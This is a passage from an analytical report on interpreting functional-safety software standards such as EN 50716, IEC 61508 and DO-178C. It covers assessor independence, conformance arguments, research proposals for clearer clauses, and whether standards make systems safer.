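An assessor appointed under clauses 5.1.2.4 to 5.1.2.7 of EN 50716 may belong to the supplier, the customer or a third party, but must be "organizationally independent" of everyone with another role in the project. The assessor must also have the authority to carry out the assessment.

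CENELEC doesn't define "organizationally independent". Suppose the assessor and the project manager work in different departments but report to the same director, who has promised to deliver the trains by June. One reader would accept the separate departments as enough, but another would point to the stated objective of keeping safety judgements free from pressure by supervisors. The parties should add this question to the interpretation record too and settle it before the assessor starts.

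The other two standards adjust the required independence to the integrity level.

| Standard | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| EN 50716 | SIL 1 and 2: organisationally independent of the project | SIL 3 and 4: the same |
| IEC 61508-1 | SIL 1: independent person; SIL 2: independent person or department | SIL 3: independent department or organisation; SIL 4: independent organisation |
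| ISO 26262-2 | ASIL A: no assessment required; ASIL B: assessment recommended, by someone who didn't create the work | ASIL C: someone outside the team; ASIL D: someone independent of the department in management, resources and authority to release |

Where IEC 61508-1 offers two options for the assessor's independence, the choice depends on the organisation and other factors, as Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* notes. A new or complicated design calls for the more independent assessor, but the parties have to decide what counts as new or complicated.

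An "independent organisation" doesn't have to be another company. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces an answer from IEC that a company may use its own staff if they are skilled in this work and have separate management and resources from the developers. A small company may have to hire an outsider even when the requirement is only for an independent person. Intertek (2026) warns that suppliers who arrange independent assessment late can face rework, delays and challenges to their SIL claims. Intertek sells assessments, but the warning is reasonable because a new assessor may question interpretations of the standard that the supplier has already built on.

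An independent assessor who lacks competence is of little use. EN 50716 lists what an assessor must know, but one entry requires the assessor to "have / strive to continually gain" sufficient experience in safety principles. A beginner who is striving to gain that experience would meet this requirement if it were read literally.

### Who decides

Under EN 50716, the validator releases the software. The assessor reaches a conclusion, but the clauses on assessment give the assessor no veto over the release. The validator must also have the power to "require" further tests, whereas the assessor may only "ask for" more work. In principle, a supplier could release the door software over the assessor's objection.

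It would then have to persuade the safety authority, which can approve or refuse the train without ruling on what a clause means. Depending on its legal powers, the authority might accept a non-conformity it considers harmless, or refuse software that conforms. If the supplier and customer want a ruling on the meaning of a clause, their contract should name someone to give it.

### Choosing a lenient assessor

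A supplier who chooses and pays the assessor has a reason to prefer one who accepts the cheaper reading of the standard, and an assessor who wants the next contract has a reason to accept that reading. The 61508 Association acknowledges that certification is a commercial relationship and recommends that certifiers adopt safeguards for their impartiality.

The evidence that suppliers shop around for lenient assessors is limited. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway mention anecdotes about such assessors, which suggest to them that people interpret and apply standards differently, but they offer no measurements.

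There is better evidence that assessors differ, which would give suppliers a reason to shop around. exida, a certification company, checks how likely users are to misuse a product by accident. Its advisory council of end users strongly suggested this interpretation of IEC 61508, and exida reports that many other certification programmes don't include such a check. The maker of a confusing control panel could therefore save work by choosing another certifier, though this doesn't show how many makers do so.

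An outsider would also find it hard to tell when a supplier is looking for a lenient assessor, because a supplier with an unusual but sound method may look for an assessor who understands it. Researchers could at least test whether the supplier's choice affects the verdict by giving the same files to assessors chosen by suppliers and assessors picked at random.

Accreditation is the best-known safeguard. A national body such as UKAS in Britain checks a certifier's competence and impartiality against ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for certifying products. But accreditation is optional in functional safety, and the 61508 Association points out that accreditation audits are intermittent and examine only samples. Accreditation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good certificate. Fusani adds that the certification body sets its own, mostly qualitative, criteria. Accreditation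 therefore probably protects better against conflicts of interest than against an assessor's sincere but lenient reading of the standard.

Individual assessors can register with CASS. The 61508 Association's *CASS Assessors* lists five layers of requirements, from academic qualifications to experience as an assessor and knowledge of the CASS method. Applicants also need a proposer and a referee. These requirements exclude beginners but don't measure how strict an assessor is.

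If the customer appoints the assessor, the supplier no longer controls the choice, but a customer whose order of trains is overdue may want a favourable verdict as much as the supplier does.

Letting the buyer see the interpretation record would probably help more. Certification reports are generally confidential, so a buyer with only the certificate can't tell whether the certifier accepted 60% coverage where another would have asked for 100%. The record would let the buyer question the interpretation and the reason for it, whatever the motives of the people who agreed to it.

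### Where shared interpretations come from

The supplier and assessor can get outside help with interpretation, but the sources of help vary in authority. A change to the standard itself has the most authority. A corrigendum corrects errors in the published text, and an amendment changes or adds requirements. Both are slow. CENELEC issued a corrigendum to EN 50128 in 2014, three years after the edition it corrected, and the amendment to EN 50716 is due almost three and a half years after the standard.

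IEC can also publish an interpretation sheet, a short official explanation of a clause, after a vote by its national committees. The foreword of EN 50716 directs questions to the user's national committee but sets no deadline for a reply. A project team with a test campaign next month can send a question, but it will need its own interpretation in the meantime.

Informal answers are quicker to find but can go out of date. The IEC answer about in-house assessors that Omron reproduces has a 2005 copyright notice and cites clause 8.2.12 of IEC 61508-1. According to The CASS Scheme Association, that clause in the 2010 edition covers who receives the assessment results, and the independence rules are in 8.2.15 and 8.2.16. The advice may still be sound, but a supplier should check it against the current text before putting it in a record.

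CASS began after IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508. According to The 61508 Association's *CASS*, the British government sponsored the scheme to provide an industry-wide assessment approach and interpretation of the standard. Its members include certification bodies such as DEKRA, DNV and UL Solutions, so its interpretation has some influence in practice. If a certifier doesn't use CASS's templates, the product's owner can still use them to challenge the certifier's approach.

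CASS is not binding. Its guide states that the templates don't replace the standard, and the December 2023 version is still numbered as a draft. The 61508 Association's guidance is not binding either, and both organisations disclaim liability for their guidance. The parties can make a guide binding between themselves by citing a particular version in their contract.

In European railways, notified bodies check trains and equipment against EU specifications. Their coordination group, NB-Rail, publishes "recommendations for use" that give common answers to disputed questions. EU law requires notified bodies to apply the group's documents as general guidance, which is stronger than a voluntary guide but weaker than a requirement. The recommendations don't bind a software assessor under EN 50716, who has a different task and may work for a different organisation.

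In aviation, DO-248C accompanies the software standard DO-178C. It answers common questions about the standard, discusses difficult topics at length and explains the reasons for the standard's objectives. It adds no requirements, but it gives developers and certifiers an explanation from the organisation that published the standard. Annexes C and D of EN 50716 offer a little explanation of this kind, though they mostly describe methods and techniques. DO-178C also lets developers use alternative methods that they have agreed with the certifiers, as Graydon and Holloway note, so the people who will judge the result decide whether a method is acceptable.

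### Conformance arguments

Once the parties agree on how to read a requirement, the supplier must show that its evidence satisfies that reading. A checklist such as a CASS template matches each requirement with a document. A conformance argument, which researchers proposed in 2012, also explains why the document satisfies the requirement. It resembles a safety case, but its main claim is that the software conforms, and it divides that claim by requirement instead of by hazard.

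On a checklist, the door project might write "code review report 14" beside the requirement for readable source code. A conformance argument would need evidence for three smaller claims:

- The review procedure told reviewers to look for code that was hard to read.
- The reviewers had the necessary skills and followed the procedure.
- The programmers rewrote the code that the reviewers had flagged.

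If the reviewers looked only for wrong results, report 14 would still exist and the checklist would still be complete, but the argument would have no evidence for its first claim. The supplier might notice this before the assessor did.

Smaller claims also leave less to disagree about. Two assessors may differ over whether a test plan is "adequate" but are more likely to agree on whether it would reveal a fault in a particular branch.

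The researchers tried the method on an aviation requirement for accurate and consistent source code. They divided it into claims such as that arithmetic never overflows and that every variable has a starting value. Auditors from American and European certification authorities found that the argument helped them understand the evidence, which came from a special technique for analysing floating-point calculations. This is encouraging, but the researchers were reporting on their own method, and they didn't test whether auditors who used the argument agreed with one another more often.

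The main drawback is the time it takes to write the arguments. If a standard has 300 applicable requirements and each takes three hours to argue, the supplier needs 900 hours, or about six months of one engineer's time. Reusable patterns for common requirements would reduce this. exida prepares such a document, which it calls a safety case, for every product it certifies, so at least one company finds the work worthwhile. A smaller supplier could write arguments only for the clauses in its interpretation record.

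A conformance argument can still end in a dispute. Somebody has to judge whether the reviewers had "the necessary skills", and an assessor may reject a clearly stated interpretation. The notation can be ambiguous too. In the diagrams that engineers often use for such arguments, a box may refer to a document that defines the system. This could mean that the real system matches the document, that the argument is about the system described there, or only that the document gives more details. An assessor would need evidence for the first meaning but not for the other two.

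Even a flawless conformance argument doesn't show that the software is safe. In *5 Criteria for Credibility*, Jackson (2013) gives "S was built using IEC61508" as an example of process evidence and considers such arguments minimally credible, acceptable for consumers but not for producers.

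## Writing standards that leave less to dispute

An interpretation record settles what a clause means for only one project, so the next supplier has to start again. A clearer clause would settle it for everyone. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed ways to write clearer clauses. Some proposals concern the wording, and others concern how committees work and test drafts.

### How a committee arrives at unclear text

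A working group usually drafts a standard, and most of its members work for companies that will have to follow it. National committees then comment on the draft and vote. Knight (2012), in *A Standard for Standards?*, calls such processes informal and ad hoc. For example, anyone could join SC-205, the committee that revised the aviation software standard DO-178B, and unpaid volunteers managed its work. Its terms of reference required it to strive to minimise changes to the existing text and consider the economic impact of any modification.

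Such a rule protects companies that have built their procedures around the old wording. It also preserves sentences that different companies interpret differently. SC-205 could correct clear errors, but an ambiguous sentence doesn't look like an error to someone who sees only one meaning.

Committee members may also disagree about what a standard is for. Fenton and Neil describe opposing views on whether to prescribe methods, whether to judge conformance or predict risk, and whether to examine the product or the process. A standard that has to satisfy everyone can mix these views.

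A vague phrase can be the only one that everyone on a standards committee will vote for. Suppose one member of a railway committee wants every supplier to reach 100% branch coverage, while another, whose older products reach 70%, will vote against any figure. Both can accept "a quantified measure of coverage", the phrase in EN 50716, but suppliers and assessors then have to argue about how much coverage is enough. This example is invented, because the committee's discussions are confidential.

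### Requirements that an assessor can check

Fenton and Neil want to remove clauses that an assessor can judge only by opinion. They compared software standards with BS 4792, the British safety standard for pushchairs. All 28 of its requirements concern the product, and an assessor can check every one objectively. Of the 115 requirements in Def Stan 00-55, the British defence standard for safety-critical software, 88 concerned the development process and none concerned how the finished software behaves in use.

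Their method starts by splitting a clause into single requirements and identifying the process, product or resource that each one concerns. They then replace subjective criteria with something an assessor can check. One of their examples comes from the draft of IEC 61508: source code shall be "readable, understandable, and testable". EN 50716 contained almost the same words 25 years later. Fenton and Neil split the clause into three requirements and offer four versions of the one on readability:

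1. The supplier writes a report justifying the readability of each module (a separate unit of code).
2. The report also explains how each variable is named after the real-world thing it represents.
3. Each module has at least one commented line for every four uncommented ones, and no more than 1,000 lines in total.
4. An independent reviewer with a computer science degree and five years of technical editing spends at least three hours on each module. The reviewer must rate it 3 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4.

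An assessor can check any of these versions without deciding whether the code is readable. Fenton and Neil admit that much of the subjectivity remains. The first version only makes the supplier responsible for the judgement, and a bad report would satisfy it. The fourth relies on the reviewer's opinion and takes a lot of time, with at least 600 hours of review needed for a project with 200 modules.

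The method works less well for independence. Under the draft of IEC 61508, a supplier had to treat all the software in a system as safety-related unless it could demonstrate "adequate independence" between the safety functions and the others. Fenton and Neil propose that the supplier list the functions, check every pair of one safety function and one other function, and put any function that is not independent of a safety function in group A with the safety functions. A train computer with 6 safety functions and 10 others would need 60 checks, which is manageable. But their definition of independence stops at "provided that...", with a note that someone needs to expand it. Assessors disagree about this missing condition, as in the earlier example of two lane-keeping programs that share a sensor library.

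The last step is also incomplete. The whole system counts as safety-related if group B, which holds the independent functions, is empty, but Fenton and Neil give no rule for when it is not empty. Presumably only group A would then be safety-related, though a supplier would have to guess.

Fenton and Neil also think the standards are too large for anyone to evaluate. They would divide each standard into "ministandards", each covering one subject, such as the maintenance process or the requirements specification. (They count seven in the draft of IEC 61508 but list eight.) Researchers could then ask whether suppliers that follow the maintenance ministandard more closely introduce fewer faults when they change their software, and whether the benefit is worth the cost.

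This would make research easier, but some techniques may work only in combination. Graydon and Holloway warn that a standard's value might not depend solely on the value of its parts. Separate documents could also come to use different vocabulary.

### Analysing the definitions

Related standards do not always define terms the same way. IEC 61511 deliberately defines at least 14 terms, including "software" and "safety function", differently from its parent standard, IEC 61508. Ladkin's *Principles of Conceptual Analysis for Electrotechnical Terminology* (2024), published in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional association, gives this example and proposes nine principles for writing definitions. Under these principles, a committee should, among other things, work out which kinds of thing a term relates to, use terms for things that people can observe directly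 or indirectly, and write definitions in a formal logic so that software can check them for contradictions.

Ladkin's main example is "reliability", which IEC's vocabulary defines as the "ability to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. The analysis goes roughly like this:

1. "As required" implies that somebody has stated a requirement, so the definition depends on a specification that it doesn't mention.
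2. Performing as required without failure is the same as behaving according to that specification.
3. Reliability therefore becomes "behaviour conformant with its specification" over the given time and under the given conditions. A device either has this property or lacks it.
4. Engineers also use the word for a number, such as the proportion of demands on which a device works. Any estimate of that number needs a level of confidence, because the same test results support different figures at different levels.

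IEC's vocabulary uses "reliability" for both an ability and a probability, although IEC guidelines forbid giving one term two meanings. The SIL tables in IEC 61508 use the numerical sense but leave out the confidence level, and this omission is one source of the disputes over "proven in use" described earlier.

Two parties can both be right about the facts and still disagree about whether a service is reliable if they have different ideas of its "intended function". Ladkin's housemate kept losing her telephone connection because engineers from the network operator, Deutsche Telekom, moved it to the junction box at her street address, when her line ran to a box on another building. The operator considered its service reliable because it supplied a working connection at the registered address, but the housemate had no working telephone. A specification that named the box would have prevented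 the dispute.

Analysis can also reveal a requirement that nobody can meet. An IEC report on combining safety and cybersecurity defines a "security environment" as an area "where all relevant security countermeasures are in place and effective". Ladkin doubts that such a place can exist. In 2024 the report was being turned into a technical specification with binding requirements, which would have obliged suppliers to establish a security environment.

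Automated checks have limits. For most interesting mathematical theories, no program can find every contradiction, and Ladkin has no rule yet for choosing which definitions to check together. Someone must also translate the English into logic before a program can check it. If a term such as "functions" has two readings, the translator must choose one, and the program checks only that reading.

### One clause rewritten in two ways

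Ladkin's principles suggest a different way to rewrite the clause on readable code. Readability relates a piece of code to a reader, a task and a period of time, none of which the clause mentions. To make it observable, the committee could write:

*A programmer who knows the language but did not work on the module shall be given the source code and ten sets of inputs. Within 30 minutes, the programmer shall predict the module's output correctly for at least nine of them.*

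Here is how two imaginary modules would fare under this rule and under the comment rule, Fenton and Neil's third version.

| Module | Comment rule | Prediction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80 lines of code with names like "a1", plus 20 comments such as "add one to a1" | passes | fails, with 5 correct |
| 60 lines with clear names and no comments | fails | passes, with 10 correct |

The comment rule gives the wrong result in both cases, at least if the aim is for other people to understand the code. But a tool can apply it to a thousand modules in seconds, and two assessors will always get the same result.

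The prediction rule is closer to the purpose of the clause but less repeatable. Suppose programmers predict a module's output correctly 85% of the time. The chance that one of them gets at least nine out of ten right is about 54%, so two separate tests would give different verdicts about half the time. Using more programmers and more inputs would make the verdicts more consistent, but at a higher cost. A committee could use the comment rule for most modules and reserve the prediction rule for the few that control something dangerous. It would also have to decide whether readability is worth the money, which nobody has to do under the present wording.

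### Testing whether a standard supports its claims

A clear clause may still require the wrong evidence. *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards* (Graydon and Kelly, 2013) describes a way to find such faults. An analyst first writes down the claim that conformance is meant to support, for example that the software's contribution to hazards is acceptable. The analyst then arranges the standard's objectives and required evidence beneath that claim, as in a safety case, and looks for vague terms, hidden assumptions and missing evidence. Finally, the analyst checks each problem against the standard's text to rule out misreadings.

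Graydon and Kelly tried this on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Committees and experts had already reviewed the standard several times. The criticism produced 173 issues, of which Graydon and Kelly discarded 52 in the final check. Of the 121 that remained, 60 concerned missing or inadequate evidence, 28 concerned misleading or inadequate explanations, and 33 were other faults, mainly vagueness.

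One of the standard's objectives is a clear definition of the security problem, but the standard never requires the evaluator to check that the definition is clear. Graydon and Kelly would add that check, even though evaluators might judge clarity differently, because imperfect evidence is better than none. The standard also requires the supplier to provide source code detailed enough to build the product from, but it requires too little evidence that the supplier built the product from that code. An evaluator might therefore carefully study a different version from the one on sale.

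The work took one researcher several weeks, which is little effort for a widely used standard. But the researcher wasn't a security specialist, and Graydon and Kelly had no objective measure of which issues mattered, so a second analyst might have produced a different list.

The method would also work on clause 4.10 of EN 50716, under which an assessor relies mainly on inspecting documents. The claim is that the project applied its chosen techniques, and the evidence is a set of reports. This assumes that the engineers wrote the reports as they did the work, but Fusani and Lami found that engineers often do not. Rewording "where appropriate" would not have revealed this problem. The committee could ask for dated records that the test tools produce automatically, which would cost suppliers very little.

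A committee could make such analysis easier by publishing its reasons. SC-205 did so for DO-178C, but according to Graydon and Holloway, its rationale covers only some objectives, does so briefly, and doesn't form an overall argument. Even one sentence of rationale can help. The two assessors in the earlier example disagreed about what a substitute for data flow analysis had to achieve. If EN 50716 had stated that the technique is meant to show that only intended values reach each use of a variable, the second assessor would clearly have been right.

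### Changing how committees work

Knight's "standard for standards" would apply to the committees and publishers. It has five parts:

- Independent experts, paid by the standards organisation, review the technical content from the start, and the standard lists their names.
- Language experts check that the text is clear, unambiguous and complete.
- People try out the standard in a "laboratory" before publication, and the committee repairs what doesn't work.
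- Each edition expires after at most five years.
- Anyone can read the standard free of charge, and suppliers pay when they claim to comply with it.

The trial before publication is probably the most useful part. For clause 4.10, the organisers could give ten assessors the same project file and ask which tests they would attend. If half would attend none and half would attend all of them, "where appropriate" needs replacing, even though a language expert might find nothing wrong with the phrase.

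The five-year limit is harder to support. Knight thinks that years of extra guidance and supplements made DO-178B incomprehensible, and a new edition could replace them. But under the limit, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 would have expired in 2015, and many railway projects would have to change editions halfway through. The payment scheme also has a weakness, because a publisher paid for each claim of compliance has a reason to make compliance easy.

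Fusani and Lami's 2014 proposals are broader and less detailed. The last column of this table adds an example of how each might apply to railway software.

| Defect they describe | Action they propose | Possible use in EN 50716 |
|---|---|---|
| nobody knows how process affects product | run controlled experiments, and cover product characteristics too | compare faults found with and without data flow analysis |
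| no end users in working groups | balance the membership and include end users | ask train drivers about warning lamps |
| clauses lack clarity and completeness | set up a study group on quality requirements for standards | allow "where appropriate" only if the clause names who decides |
| little on management | add safety management and project risks | require a plan for losing key staff |
| little guidance on techniques | set up a study group that includes formal-methods experts | state how much code static analysis must cover |
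| documents written for inspectors | ask for fewer wordy documents and explain their use | combine overlapping test reports |
| evaluators interpret conformance individually | clarify their role and the procedure for showing conformance | supply the pass/fail criteria missing from clause 6.4.4.5 |

Most of these actions are sensible, but Fusani and Lami don't estimate their cost or suggest which to do first. The last action would probably prevent the most disputes. Committee members would also find it the hardest to agree on, because some existing product would fail any criterion they chose.

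Inge (2023), in *Can software engineering methods give us better software safety standards?*, treats a standard as a kind of software that an organisation, rather than a computer, executes. On this view, reviewers can use software engineering techniques to look for faults in a standard. Inge tried some of these techniques on Def Stan 00-055, the current British defence standard for programmable systems, and found them helpful.

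A committee could apply the idea by writing test cases for each clause. For the rule that an assessor must be "organizationally independent", it could describe six assessors and decide in advance which should pass. One might be the assessor from the earlier example, who shares a director with the project manager. If members can't agree on that case, they have found a fault before publication. If they agree, they could print the cases as examples.

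### Free access and machine-readable text

Outsiders need to be able to read a standard to criticise it. In 2012, Knight gave the price of IEC 61508 as $2,743 and pointed out that buyers can't examine a standard before paying for it.

The EU's Court of Justice has since opened up part of the collection. In case C-588/21 P, decided on 5 March 2024, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards and annulled the European Commission's refusal to release them. *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), by CENELEC and CEN, its sister organisation for non-electrical subjects, points out that the judgment doesn't question the copyright in these standards. The applicants' lawyers expected "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", according to Euronews (2024). National standards bodies sell copies of these documents, so free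 access threatens their income.

*Recours introduit le 6 décembre 2024* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) records a further dispute, over international standards. In December 2024, IEC and ISO asked the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision of 27 September that granted access to some of their standards. They complained that the Commission had neither consulted them nor assessed whether the public interest extended to international standards. According to the English notice, *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), they also argued that the Commission should have considered the effect on international relations.

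A separate case, C-155/24, concerned ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions, which an EU directive uses to set legal limits. IBF Solutions reports that on 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that people must have free access to international standards that a directive refers to in this way. The EU would have to bear the cost, according to *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026). CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and noted that it again did not affect copyright protection.

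For functional safety, the rulings matter most for the harmonised railway standards and may do little for readers of IEC 61508. Free access won't settle an argument between a supplier and an assessor who both already have the text. It would help students, small companies and researchers, although publishing an annotated copy may still require permission.

Machine-readable standards could help more directly with disputes. Each clause would be a record with separate fields for who must act, what they must do, at which integrity levels, and what evidence shows it. A supplier's software could then list every duty that applies to a SIL 2 project and flag those without evidence. Drafters would also notice omissions more easily, because a missing rule would leave an empty field. In the record for clause 6.4.4.5, for example, the "criteria" field would be empty. But a field can still contain vague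 wording such as "where appropriate", so the format would expose missing rules better than vague ones.

### Do precise rules hold back new methods?

The usual objection to tighter wording is that it prevents suppliers from using better methods. Fenton and Neil partly agree, since they think prescriptive rules work best for mature technology. The effect depends largely on whether a rule specifies methods or results. The comment rule would penalise a new programming language that is readable without comments, while the prediction rule would allow it. A committee can therefore specify results precisely and leave the methods open, as long as someone can measure the results. But nobody can measure the most important result, the rate of dangerous failures, before the software enters service.

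Britain's Ministry of Defence has tried both prescriptive and goal-based standards. Def Stan 00-55, issued as an interim standard in 1991, required formal methods. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes how it became a forum for the "fears and aspirations" of British safety engineers. In 2005 the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete and relied on 00-56, a goal-based standard, which requires the supplier to argue that the system is safe but doesn't prescribe methods.

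Suppliers still wanted to know what to do about software. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, presents a "standard of best practice" that a research group produced to help suppliers comply with 00-56. According to Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, adequate guidance was still hard to find, and the obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. The ministry decided to bring back 00-55 because it wanted clarity and consistency when buying software. The 2014 version is also goal-based, so it wasn't simply a return to prescribing formal methods. One country's experience can't settle the argument, but it suggests that people will look elsewhere for detailed rules if the standard doesn't contain them.

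### Do goal-based rules need better regulators?

Critics of goal-based standards say that regulators would have to understand every method a supplier might use, and be able to judge arguments as well. To test this claim, Holloway and Johnson would start in aviation, with a survey of regulators in the United States and the European Union about their education, training and daily work. Experiments would then test three hypotheses:

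- Regulators know enough to judge whether a system complies with current standards.
- They don't know enough to judge which of several arguments for the same conclusion is strongest.
- They don't know enough to judge a safety argument that doesn't rely on compliance with current standards.

Holloway and Johnson consider the first hypothesis almost certainly true for aviation. If experiments confirmed the other two, a regulator would need to train its staff before moving to goal-based rules. The experimenters would have to invent a system realistic enough to be worth assessing but simple enough to have a right answer. They would also need regulators to take part, and Holloway and Johnson think the chance of recruiting a statistically useful number is close to zero. Only the second hypothesis might be testable on people other than regulators.

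The objection applies to existing standards too. An assessor applying EN 50716, which most people would call prescriptive, already has to judge an argument when deciding whether a substitute for data flow analysis "can be justified".

### Would clearer standards make systems safer?

A standard could be free of ambiguity and still have no effect on accidents. Fenton and Neil came across more than 250 software engineering standards and found no evidence that any of them was effective. They were more worried that the standards' wording generally made it impossible ever to find out.

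Graydon and Holloway organised a workshop on this problem in 2014. They concluded that little is known about whether safety standards for software "work", and that people don't agree on what the word means. They describe four possible meanings:

- Conformance limits the uncertainty about whether the software is safe or correct.
- The standard makes particular known mistakes rarer or easier to catch.
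- It teaches developers good practice or keeps incompetent ones out of the industry.
- It gives certifiers the power to insist on improvements.

Clear wording matters most for the first meaning and may hardly matter for the last. A good certifier can use the vague clause requiring readable code to make a supplier rewrite a dreadful module, and replacing it with a precise rule about comments would take that power away. However, a bad certifier could use the same clause to demand pointless changes, or could accept the dreadful module.

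Supporters of standards often point to aviation's safety record. Graydon and Holloway find this unconvincing because careful developers might follow the standard but build safe aircraft for other reasons. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would still produce acceptably safe software without any standard. Some evidence also suggests that mistakes in requirements are a bigger problem than mistakes in programming, in which case clearer rules for programmers would address the smaller problem.

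Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose a theory of how conformance could support a safety claim. DO-178C has 26 objectives for software at level D and 71 at level A, the most critical. In their view, meeting more objectives should make people more confident that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If *p* is the probability that it has none, and *q* is the probability that faulty software fails on any one flight, the chance of completing *n* flights without a failure is

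*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as the number of flights grows. With *p* = 0.99, the chance stays above 99% however many flights there are. With *q* = 0.001, the second term is close to zero after 10,000 flights.

Certifiers also want some protection in case the software has faults, which has to come from experience. Rushby and colleagues calculate that when *p* is above 0.9, the prediction is comfortably above its minimum if the aircraft has already completed more than a tenth of the flights it covers. About 1,000 test flights would therefore support a prediction for roughly the first 10,000 flights, which would in turn support one for the first 100,000. That fits the way a fleet grows, but the calculation depends on *p*, which nobody has measured.

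Rushby and colleagues would estimate it by asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that have met a particular group of objectives and say how many might ever fail because of a fault those objectives should prevent. They would also count how many such systems have been in service without a failure. Then they would ask certifiers whether the whole model seems plausible.

This theory is perhaps the best reason to care about clear wording. An estimate of *p* describes software that assessors have judged to conform. If one assessor passes projects that another would fail, the estimate averages strict and lenient verdicts and is little help in predicting how the next project will turn out. Clear clauses wouldn't make *p* high, but they are needed for an estimate of it to mean much.

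*Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (McDermid, 2014) proposes a more modest test, which checks whether a standard's higher integrity levels reduce uncertainty more than its lower ones. Experts could first check this on paper. If the results were promising, researchers could run an experiment, perhaps with students, and then use data from companies. McDermid speculates that EN 50128 would fail because of the way it states its requirements. That seems likely for SIL 3 and SIL 4, because the standard's successor requires the same techniques for both.

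Graydon and Holloway also suggest surveying assessors to see whether they interpret a requirement the same way. A survey would be fairly cheap, though the few who reply may not be typical.

These 2014 papers contain plans but no results. Most of the work done has been on the text of standards. Graydon and Kelly analysed the Common Criteria, Inge ran a trial on Def Stan 00-055, and Ladkin rewrote definitions. All three found things to improve, but none measured whether assessors agreed more often afterwards or whether any product became safer.

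Studies of standards in use need defect records, which companies rarely release because competitors or lawyers might exploit them. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect the records, remove the names and pass them to researchers. Companies could also let some engineers take part in experiments during working hours, much as they already let them review technical papers.
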